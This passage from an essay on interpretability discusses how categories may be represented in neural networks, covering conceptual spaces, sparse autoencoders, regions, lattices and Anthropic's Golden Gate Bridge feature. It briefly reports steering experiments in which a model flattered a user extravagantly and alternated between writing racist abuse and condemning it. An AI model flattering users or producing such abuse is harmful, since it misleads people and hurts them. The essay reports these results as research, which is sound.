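Convexity is an extra condition, though. Hernández Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* describes a more general framework, in which an object belongs to a concept if its values on all the dimensions put it inside the concept's region, whatever the region's shape. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* also defines weaker conditions, such as connectedness, which roughly means that the region is in one piece.

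### Three prototypes and an orange

Gärdenfors combines convexity with prototypes, the most typical examples of each category. Every shade belongs to the category of the nearest prototype. Suppose we ignore brightness and place three prototypes on a plane: red at (6, 2), yellow at (0, 8) and blue at (0, −6). An orange at (4, 6) has these squared distances:

- to red: 2² + 4² = 20
- to yellow: 4² + 2² = 20
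- to blue: 4² + 12² = 160

The orange is on the border between red and yellow, which is the line y = x + 2. The border between red and blue is the line 3x + 4y = 1. A shade is therefore red if y < x + 2 and 3x + 4y > 1. If two shades meet both conditions, so does every shade between them, which makes the red region convex. With ordinary straight-line distance, each prototype's region is convex, however many prototypes there are and wherever they are.

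Every shade that isn't on a border now has exactly one category, although nothing in the space changes abruptly at the borders. The shades at (4, 5.9) and (4, 6.1) are only 0.2 apart, but one is red and the other is yellow. The red one is much closer to that yellow shade than to the red prototype, which is 4.4 away. Whether there is a real gap between the categories depends on which shades occur. If only shades close to the three prototypes occurred, the categories would be discrete in the same way as the days of the week in Llama.

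Borders can also be vague. If (0, 8) and (1, 7) are equally typical yellows, a shade at (4, 5.5) is red when we use the first to represent yellow, but yellow when we use the second.

### Where the borders come from

The borders depend only on the prototypes and how we measure distance, so a small change to either can put the same shade of orange in a different category.

| Change | Distance to red | Distance to yellow | Category |
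|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.5 | On the border |
| Move the yellow prototype to (1, 7) | 4.5 | 3.2 | Yellow |
| Double the scale of the vertical dimension | 8.2 | 5.7 | Yellow |
| Double the scale of the horizontal dimension | 5.7 | 8.2 | Red |

Convexity doesn't help to choose between these borders. As Douven and Gärdenfors point out, any plane through colour space divides it into two convex regions, and few such divisions are natural. Prototypes don't solve the problem either. A prototype is the most typical member of a category, so we need the category first. This is still true if we calculate the prototype by averaging known examples, since somebody has to decide what they are examples of.

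Whether a category is convex depends on the dimensions of the space. "Grue" is not convex in any known similarity space, but it would be if one of the dimensions ran from grue to bleen. Similarity ratings give a reason to reject that dimension, since people don't see a green emerald and a blue one as alike just because both are grue. The theory therefore relies on people's sense of similarity, which was also Quine's starting point.

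Douven and Gärdenfors argue that natural concepts are the ones in a well-designed system, which is informative, easy to learn and light on memory. One of their criteria is that things in the same category should be as similar as possible, and things in different categories as different as possible. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal had turned this criterion into a score in 2007. If sim(x, y) is the similarity of two shades on a scale from 0 to 1, the score of a division is

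W = Σ sim(x, y) over pairs in the same category + Σ (1 − sim(x, y)) over pairs in different categories

Researchers used a computer to find the best divisions of 330 standard colour samples into three, four, five and six categories. The results closely resembled the colour vocabularies of many languages. Because colour space is uneven, some divisions are better than others, and nobody has to specify the prototypes in advance.

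This is good evidence that colour categories aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are unique, because some very different divisions scored almost as well as the best one. The researchers also chose the number of categories, much as they would choose the size of a dictionary.

### What the latents in DINOv2 respond to

A vision model also has a space of activations, and its categories could be directions or regions in that space. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, using DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from unlabelled images. DINOv2 cuts an image into 256 patches and computes an activation of 768 numbers for each one. It also computes activations for five extra tokens that have no location in the image. One summarises the image, and the other four, called registers, are places the model can use to store general information.

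The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents, eight of which could be active on each token. To make the results more repeatable, they required every latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The autoencoder accounted for over 88% of the variation.

They then looked at which latents mattered most for three tasks:

- For recognising objects, the most important latents often included "Elsewhere" latents. One of these fires on the patches around a rabbit but not on the rabbit itself, and it stops firing if the rabbit is removed from the image.
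- For dividing an image into objects, the top 50 latents all fired along edges and outlines.
- For judging depth, there were three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes in texture or sharpness.

Hundreds of other latents fired only on the registers. They responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting and motion blur.

For the "Elsewhere" latents, the same patch of grass can belong to the category in one image but not in another, depending on whether there is a rabbit nearby. Someone who looked only at a map of where such a latent fires could easily misread the category and conclude that DINOv2 uses the background to recognise rabbits.

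### What didn't fit separate directions

Fel and colleagues had started from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a few features are active at a time and their directions are nearly at right angles. Several of their measurements didn't fit this well:

- Three latents fired across the whole dataset and tracked whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.
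- Many directions were more closely aligned than random ones would be, and the 100 most important latents for each task were concentrated in relatively few dimensions.
- Some pairs of latents had nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts.
- The patches of a single image formed a connected, low-dimensional cloud, with smooth changes across the image. This remained true after the researchers removed the information about position.

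Not all of this is evidence against directions. We'd expect opposite pairs when latents can't be negative, as with the dense latents in Gemma. Fel and colleagues also suggest the autoencoder may crowd its directions together simply because the activations vary more in some dimensions than in others. The connected clouds are harder to explain away, because they appear in the activations even without an autoencoder.

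### A patch as a sum of mixtures

To explain these observations, Fel and colleagues proposed the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It describes an activation as a sum of mixtures, each made from a small group of landmark points called archetypes:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j in group i, and wᵢⱼ is its share of the mixture. A patch showing a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of left, centre and right, and a mixture of near and far. Only a few groups are active for any one patch. The name comes from the Minkowski sum of several shapes, which is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each shape.

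In the proposal, which draws on Gärdenfors, archetypes are the prototypes and the convex regions around them are the categories. A patch can belong to several categories at once if they come from different groups, such as "rabbit" and "near". Within a group, a patch can lie anywhere between the archetypes, but its shares of them must add up to 1, so a larger share of "rabbit" means a smaller share of something else. In a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, one latent can increase without any other decreasing.

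Part of Fel and colleagues' argument is a proof that adding together the outputs of a model's attention heads always gives a sum of mixtures. Each head outputs one mixture, which is a weighted average of vectors with positive weights that add up to 1. But the vectors come from the tokens of the current image, so the proof doesn't show that fixed archetypes, such as "rabbit", recur from image to image.

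The researchers also made three measurements, which they call preliminary.

First, when they moved in a straight line from one patch's activation to another's, they quickly left the region where real activations lie. A path through neighbouring activations stayed close to the data, but the way they built the path almost guarantees this. I don't think this result favours the hypothesis much, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The data could still fit the hypothesis if different patches use different groups, or if real patches fill only part of the available space.

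They also found that mixtures of about ten archetypes per image could reconstruct the image's patches as accurately as the sparse autoencoder. This is evidence that the patches of one image lie in a simple shape, but fitting ten points to a single image is easier than building a dictionary for all images. The archetypes also tended to be active in clusters, as expected if they come in groups, though other structures could produce clusters too.

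Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer may not determine the groups. Fel and colleagues prove that the same overall shape can generally be built from different sets of smaller ones. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one upside down, and also of three line segments. The same activations could therefore come from two properties with three archetypes each or from three properties with two each. The six two-note chords were similarly ambiguous, with two equally good analyses. Fel and colleagues think that attention weights and earlier layers could help decide between the possible groupings.

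### Regions in a language model

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, looked for regions directly in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that covers the activation space with bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has its own centre and ten directions along which its members mainly vary. If an activation x belongs to region k, then

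x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

where μ_k is the centre, the columns of W_k are the ten directions, z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. The researchers trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions.

The regions ranged from broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction, to narrow, such as one for the word "National". Within the "National" region, different directions separated sports leagues from historic registers and political committees. Increasing the number of regions produced more narrow ones, but Llama's were still mostly broad with 32,000 regions, while many of Gemma's were tied to particular words.

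The model gives every activation a degree of membership in each region, and these degrees add up to 1. In the colour example, suppose the three prototypes are the centres of equally common, round clouds with a standard deviation of 1. The shade at (4, 5.5) is then 95% red and 5% yellow. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 58% red and 42% yellow. In this simple case, the most likely category is always the one with the nearest centre, so the borders are the same as those given by Gärdenfors's prototypes.

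Regions can therefore overlap, but more membership in one means less in the others. A report about tennis in England can fully activate both a tennis latent and an England latent, but it has to divide its membership between a tennis region and an England region, or belong to a separate region for English tennis. Its offset within a region can represent some of the information that membership leaves out.

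A familiar category may also span several regions. "Emotions", for instance, covered neighbouring regions for feelings such as happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 670 regions and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20% shared one with all three. As with sparse autoencoders, researchers choose the number of regions, and the method would divide even a smooth continuum into regions.

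Regions were easier to interpret than latents. On average, interpretable parts made up 96% of the total length of the parts in the region-based decomposition, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. This comparison favours regions, because the region-based method splits each activation into only two parts, a centre and an offset, and because the researchers used different tests for the two methods.

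The experiments that changed the model's activations are more persuasive. In Gemma, the researchers tried to isolate the information about which continent something belongs to, so that changing it would change the model's answer to match. They scored 86% with regions and 72% with a sparse autoencoder. The regions' centres alone were enough for this task. But in a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced the score from 80% to 39%. So the region alone can encode a category such as a continent, but other information depends on where an activation lies within its region.

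Moving an activation towards a region's centre also steered the model's writing better than adding a latent's direction in most of the settings tested, but telling the model what to write about worked better still.

### When latents can match a region

Researchers name latents after the inputs on which they fire. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore define a category as a set of inputs and ask when the set for one or more latents can match it. These sets can overlap, and one can contain another.

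With ReLU, a latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. For a finite set of inputs, this leads to two conditions:

- One latent can match a category exactly if and only if the smallest convex region around the members doesn't meet the smallest convex region around the non-members.
- A group of latents that must all fire together can match it if and only if the smallest convex region around the members contains no non-members.

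The red region in the colour example shows the difference. The shade at (6, 9) is yellow and the one at (6, −5) is blue, but the point halfway between them, (6, 2), is the red prototype. So no single straight boundary can separate red from both yellow and blue.

Two latents are enough to identify red. One fires when x − y > −2, which includes the red and blue prototypes, and the other fires when 3x + 4y > 1, which includes the red and yellow ones. Both latents are polysemantic, but they fire together only on red. Someone who studied each latent separately might conclude that neither represented a category, even though the two together identify red exactly.

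Some ordinary categories, such as the vivid colours, fail both conditions. On this plane, the vivid colours form a ring around grey, so any convex region that contains them all also contains grey. No group of ReLU latents that must all fire together can pick out the vivid colours without including grey. But if saturation were a separate dimension, one latent with a suitable threshold could pick them out, so the result depends on how the network arranges its activations.

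The conditions show which matches are possible, but not which ones training finds. Zhang and colleagues tested real dictionaries, from 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, on the task of recognising words by their first letters. For each letter or longer prefix, they found the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter or prefix. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something more like "b near the start of a word or part of a word".

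The latents were also not nested the way the prefixes are. All words that begin with "tw" begin with "t", but the latent for "tw" was sometimes nested under the one for "w". Of 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes, only 0.8% had latents nested in the same way, and 39% had the same latent for both prefixes.

These results make one case of feature absorption look more like two overlapping categories and less like a specific category taking members from a general one that contains it. In one dictionary, the latent for "s" didn't fire on 682 tokens that begin with "s", and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st". The "st" latent also fired on "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s", so neither category seems to contain the other.

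### Categories ordered by shared attributes

Zhang and colleagues organised their latents with formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that defines a category by both its members and their attributes. The members must be all the things that have the attributes, and the attributes must be all those that the members share.

The red rubber ball, the red wooden block, the yellow wooden croquet ball and the yellow rubber ball can be described using only the attributes red, round and wooden. The red ball and the block form a category because red is the only attribute they share and nothing else is red. The red ball, the block and the croquet ball don't form one. Every two of them share an attribute, but all three share none, and the only category that contains them all also contains the yellow rubber ball. So the method excludes imperfect communities like this one, but only because we gave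 it the attributes.

The categories form a lattice, an ordering in which any two categories have a largest category contained in both and a smallest category containing both. The largest category contained in both the red things and the round things has only the red ball in it. Categories can therefore overlap, and their overlap is itself a category, though it may be empty.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that language models represent concepts as regions of a space. Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with activation v has the attribute if v · d ≥ τ. A concept is the region of activations that meet the thresholds for all of its required attributes. "Bird" might require feathers, flight and laying eggs, and "eagle" would add hunting, so the region for eagles lies inside the one for birds. Each region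 is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. In a graded version of the theory, the probability of having an attribute rises smoothly around the threshold.

Xiong proves that these attributes always produce a lattice. But any table of yes-or-no attributes does, even a random one, so the theorem provides no evidence about language models. The evidence comes from tests on three models with words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition. GPT-4o generated the attributes and labelled which words had them. Xiong used these labels to find a direction and threshold for each attribute, then used these to predict which attributes words had. Average F1 scores were 70–83%, compared with 45–50% for random directions.

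The directions could also predict which concepts include others, as birds include eagles, with F1 scores from 57% to 77%. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about the hierarchy, but Xiong didn't change any of them to see how the output would respond, so the results don't show that the models use these attributes.

Some of the examples also raise doubts about the lattice itself. The highest-ranked words for the overlap of "horse" and "zebra" included "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a zebra. A lattice can leave the overlap empty when two categories have no members in common, but a ranking of candidate words always has a top word.

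## The Golden Gate Bridge feature: whether a named latent is a unit of the network's computation

A latent can match a category perfectly even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether the network uses a latent, researchers change its value and see how the output changes. In the best-known case, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

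*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The bridge latent came from the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

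### What activated the latent

Nearly all of the examples that activated the latent most strongly referred to the bridge. The latent also responded to more than the English name. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, the bridge latent had the highest average value of any latent in each case. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

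The latent was less specific at lower values, responding weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 examples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the ratings fell as the latent's value fell.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the latent's weak responses, with different consequences for the category. The latent's strength may represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present, which is compatible with a sharp category. Or it may represent how central an example is, with the bridge in the middle and other landmarks further out. The weak responses could also come from interference or a badly separated dictionary, or the latent's name could be slightly wrong.

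The latents with directions most similar to the Golden Gate Bridge latent's were also related to it in meaning. The nearest included latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions such as the Isle of Skye were further still. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so which latents were neighbours depended partly on the dictionary's size.

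### Forcing it high

To test the latent's influence, the researchers clamped it, holding it at a chosen value while the model generated text. When they clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this version would recommend spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

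The researchers named the latent from the texts that activated it, then changed its value in conversations where it was inactive. The effect matched the name, which is better evidence than more matching examples would be.

Two other latents in Sonnet provide stronger evidence that an intervention can change a computation and not just the topic. One fired on many kinds of programming errors, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made the model predict an error message for correct code. Lowering the activation far below zero made the model predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

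The other latent fired on functions that add numbers, including functions that call another function to do the addition. When the researchers increased its activation on code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum.

### What a large push can't show

Steering establishes that a direction can affect behaviour. It doesn't establish that the network normally uses exactly that direction.

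Suppose the later layers respond to a direction u, and a latent's direction d is 60 degrees away from it. Both directions have length 1, and the latent's usual maximum activation is 1. At that maximum, the latent contributes only 0.5 along u. At ten times the maximum, it contributes 5 along u and 8.7 at right angles to it. If the network needs a contribution of at least 1 along u to start talking about the bridge, only the larger activation is enough. A latent that roughly matches u can therefore look like a unit of the network's computation.

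The part at right angles can also cause side effects. Even a perfectly aligned latent may have strange effects at ten times its maximum, because the later layers have never received such values. When Templeton and colleagues raised a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The self-condemnation probably came partly from the model's training against abuse, so the text isn't clear evidence of what the latent represents.

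In a few cases, the researchers also tried steering with a direction they made by subtracting the activations for texts without a concept from those for texts with it. These directions usually failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the latent had succeeded. But the researchers built them from very few examples, so this was a weak test of the method.

Setting a latent to zero on inputs where it is already active avoids the problem of extreme values. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". Of the two latents with the greatest effect on the answer "sad", one represented wanting to be alone and the other sadness. The most active latents, apart from those that fired on the start of the text, included one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be", which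 were less useful for explaining the answer. A latent can therefore be among the most active in a sentence and still have little effect on what the network does next.

### Tests against simpler methods

In 2025 two groups tested sparse autoencoders on tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues review both studies in their position paper. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the 113 classification tasks described earlier on Gemma 2 9B. Latents gave no advantage even with scarce data, unequal class sizes or wrong labels, where a dictionary of ready-made concepts might be expected to help.

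Wu and colleagues had a language model write texts with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including a standard classifier and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did.

They also tested steering by asking the model to answer a request such as "where should I visit today?" while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another model judged whether the answer was fluent, addressed the request and included the concept. Putting the concept in the prompt and further training the model on responses that contained it both worked better than raising a latent.

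After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Peng and colleagues also cite more recent work with better results, partly because autoencoders can take little compute to use. In the 2026 experiments that compared latents with regions in Llama and Gemma, prompting again steered the models best.

These tests fairly measure how useful latents are for steering, but not whether latents are units of the network's computation. A prompt can change many activations in a coordinated way, and the model has been trained to respond to instructions, so raising one latent might do less than prompting even if that latent is one of the network's variables. Wu and colleagues also chose the latent that best *predicted* each concept, which may not be the one that best produces it. In Pythia, more latents marked plural nouns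 than affected the verb.

### The strong feature hypothesis

According to the strong feature hypothesis, every variable in a network's computation has its own direction, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If this is right, a long enough list of named latents would completely describe the network, and one could check the network for dangerous behaviour by going through the list.

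Sonnet's dictionary clearly lacked latents for some things the model knew. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought the dictionary was probably missing most of the features, and that the full set might be orders of magnitude larger.

But the model may represent some things as combinations of features, without a separate latent for each. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Adding latents until every city had one could hide the structure the network uses. At the extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every activation in its training data would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything about the network's computation.

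Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the input. A computer program that repeats a step needs a counter to determine when to stop, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the data. If a network had such a variable, reading the texts that activated it wouldn't reveal its purpose, because that would depend on the rest of the procedure.

The strongest argument against the hypothesis is that a system can have knowledge without storing it as a separate item. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of continuations. The program has a value for each move, but the reason for the choice is spread across the search, and no variable represents it. Even when a system has an explicit representation, something still has to use it. A network's internal representation of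 the chessboard doesn't determine a move by itself. Similarly, a latent for Arabic doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic.

The same could be true of a goal. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. If a network pursued a goal in this way, a complete list of its latents might not include that goal.

These arguments count against treating a catalogue of latents as a complete description. They don't count against the bridge latent in particular or the weak claim that *some* of a network's variables are directions, and they don't show that any given behaviour of a language model is tacit.

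### Modular addition

For example, researchers have trained small networks to do modular addition and tried to work out their computational primitives, the basic steps that make up the computation. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock.

The networks represent each number as an angle. An early analysis checked every possible input and found that the neurons in effect multiplied sines and cosines of the angles, but it didn't explain how. A later suggestion was that they used the identity

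xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with straight-line pieces approximating the squares. Further work found a different explanation, in which the neurons approximate an integral.

In a simplified version, let α and β be the angles of the two numbers, and γ the angle of a possible answer. Each neuron has its own fixed angle φ. It contributes the following amount to the answer's score:

ReLU(cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ)

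If there are many neurons with φ spread evenly around the circle, their sum approximates an integral over φ, which works out to

(4/3) |cos((α − β)/2)| cos(α + β − γ)

This is largest when γ equals α + β, which is the right answer. For 8 + 6 on the clock, the angles are 240° and 180°. They add up to 420°, which is 60° after subtracting a full turn, the angle for 2. The formula gives 2 the highest score, 1.15, compared with 1.00 for 3.

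Each neuron fires most strongly when both numbers are near a certain point on the circle. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate it most might name it "both numbers near 4". The name would fit those examples, but the neuron's role is to supply one thin strip of the area under a curve, which makes sense only together with the other neurons.

This network shows that a unit's name can be accurate without describing the unit's role. That role can also be hard to find, since several explanations seemed plausible even though researchers could test every possible input. Because the network is tiny and was trained on a single task, it can't show how Sonnet computes.

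### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even if the bridge latent is a real unit, it isn't obvious what kind of thing it represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from propositions, such as that the bridge is large. Propositions can be true or false, and a system can have different attitudes to the same one, such as believing it or having it as a goal.

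Chalmers uses "feature" as a neutral term that covers concepts, propositions and attitudes, among other things. The bridge latent seems to correspond to a concept. A latent that fires when code is unsafe may correspond to a proposition, and one that tracks the model's uncertainty may correspond to an attitude.

The latent for sycophantic praise may not represent anything in this sense. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation, the model called a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" an "unmatched genius". But people can flatter without thinking about flattery, so the latent could be part of what makes the model flatter rather than a concept of flattery.

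A list of active concepts leaves out how they fit together. The same four concepts are active whether Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France, or Greg lives in France and Anna in Italy. Chalmers describes 2024 experiments in which Feng and colleagues trained separate classifiers to find names, countries, and which name goes with which country. The last of these supplied the pairings that a list of names and countries lacks.

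Golden Gate Claude said it was the bridge, but this doesn't show that the latent represents the proposition "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". A latent that represents only the bridge could have the same effect if it made "the Golden Gate Bridge" a likely answer to almost any question, including one about what the model is.

### What fixes the content

The word "feature" can also mean either a representation or what it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call these the vehicle and the content. For the bridge latent, the vehicle is a direction in Sonnet's activations, and the content is the Golden Gate Bridge. Two dictionaries can therefore have different vehicles for the same content, and finding a vehicle doesn't establish its content.

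Philosophers disagree about what gives an internal state its content. Some appeal to information, holding that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, while others appeal to use, or what the state makes the system do. Chalmers notes that information works fairly well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories therefore combine the two. A third family of theories is based on a match in structure between the system's internal states and the thing represented.

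Judging by the information it carries, the bridge latent could represent the Golden Gate Bridge, or San Francisco landmarks with the bridge as the best example. Steering favours the bridge. But we learn little from this about what the latent's weak values mean, because the researchers set it to ten times the highest value they had observed. One could test the weak values by raising the latent slightly and checking whether the model becomes more likely to mention Alcatraz as well as the bridge.

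Research on whether language models have beliefs shows why both kinds of evidence matter. Early studies trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one described this as extracting the model's belief. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such classifiers often detected a property that merely correlated with truth in the training examples, and argued that a state must affect what the system does to count as a belief. Marks and Tegmark then used more varied data and changed the activations along the directions they found, which made models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

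Williams and colleagues also reject the search for a single true decomposition of a network. Biologists can describe a neuron as firing or describe the channels that open and close in its membrane, and neither description is more real. Williams and colleagues think we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

This is convincing for descriptions at different levels, since saying that a neuron fires doesn't conflict with saying that its channels open. It's less convincing for two dictionaries of the same size that divide the same layer into different categories. Both might be useful, but they could still lead to different predictions about what would happen if we changed a particular activation. In that case, the experiment would be evidence against at least one of them.

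### Usefulness without realism

A category can be useful without being a unit of the network's computation. Peng and colleagues argue that the 2025 tests tried autoencoders on the wrong task, because they are most useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

For example, a researcher who wants to know why people click on some headlines can train an autoencoder on headlines and look for latents that predict clicks. If one of these latents responds to surprise, the researcher can test whether surprising headlines get more clicks. The result would be about readers, so it would hold whether or not any network uses surprise in its computation.

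Categories can also help researchers test a model. If the model treats all the inputs in a category alike, researchers need to check only a few of them. The categories could be colours and shapes, or combinations such as red cubes, even if the model uses only one of these schemes.

Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete understanding of the mechanism. A category that isn't a real unit can be good enough for pragmatic work but not for a complete understanding. Whether the category is real still matters in pragmatic work when a researcher has to rely on it in untested conditions, because a category, like "grue", can fit every past example and still fail on the next one.

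### Evidence that would separate the two

If the bridge latent is a variable that Sonnet itself uses, it should affect the model's output at the values it normally takes. Setting it to zero in a text about the Golden Gate Bridge should impair the model's answers about that bridge more than its answers about the Brooklyn Bridge. If the model still answers normally, the information must also be stored elsewhere, perhaps in other latents or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. That part could be large, since the dictionaries are only known to account for at least 65% of the variation.

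A stricter test would transfer the latent's value from one text to another. A researcher could take the Golden Gate latent's value from a Chinese text, insert it while the model processes a sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge, and set any Brooklyn Bridge latent to zero. If the latent carries the bridge's identity as a unit, the model's answers about the bridge's city, its colour and the water it crosses should change together. If only the city changes, the latent is closer to representing "San Francisco". The experiment with the numbers 60 and 10 in Qwen worked this way.

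Researchers should also compare the latent with other directions, steering along each by the same modest amount. The alternatives could come from a retrained dictionary, a larger one, or a small rotation of the original direction. A real unit should predict the effects of new interventions better than these alternatives and cause fewer side effects, whereas a useful but arbitrary latent would do only about as well as many of them.

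The comparison could also show that many slightly different directions change all the model's answers about the bridge together, with none clearly better than the others. Sonnet would then have a real category for the Golden Gate Bridge, but the latent in the 34-million dictionary would be only one of many ways to pick it out.
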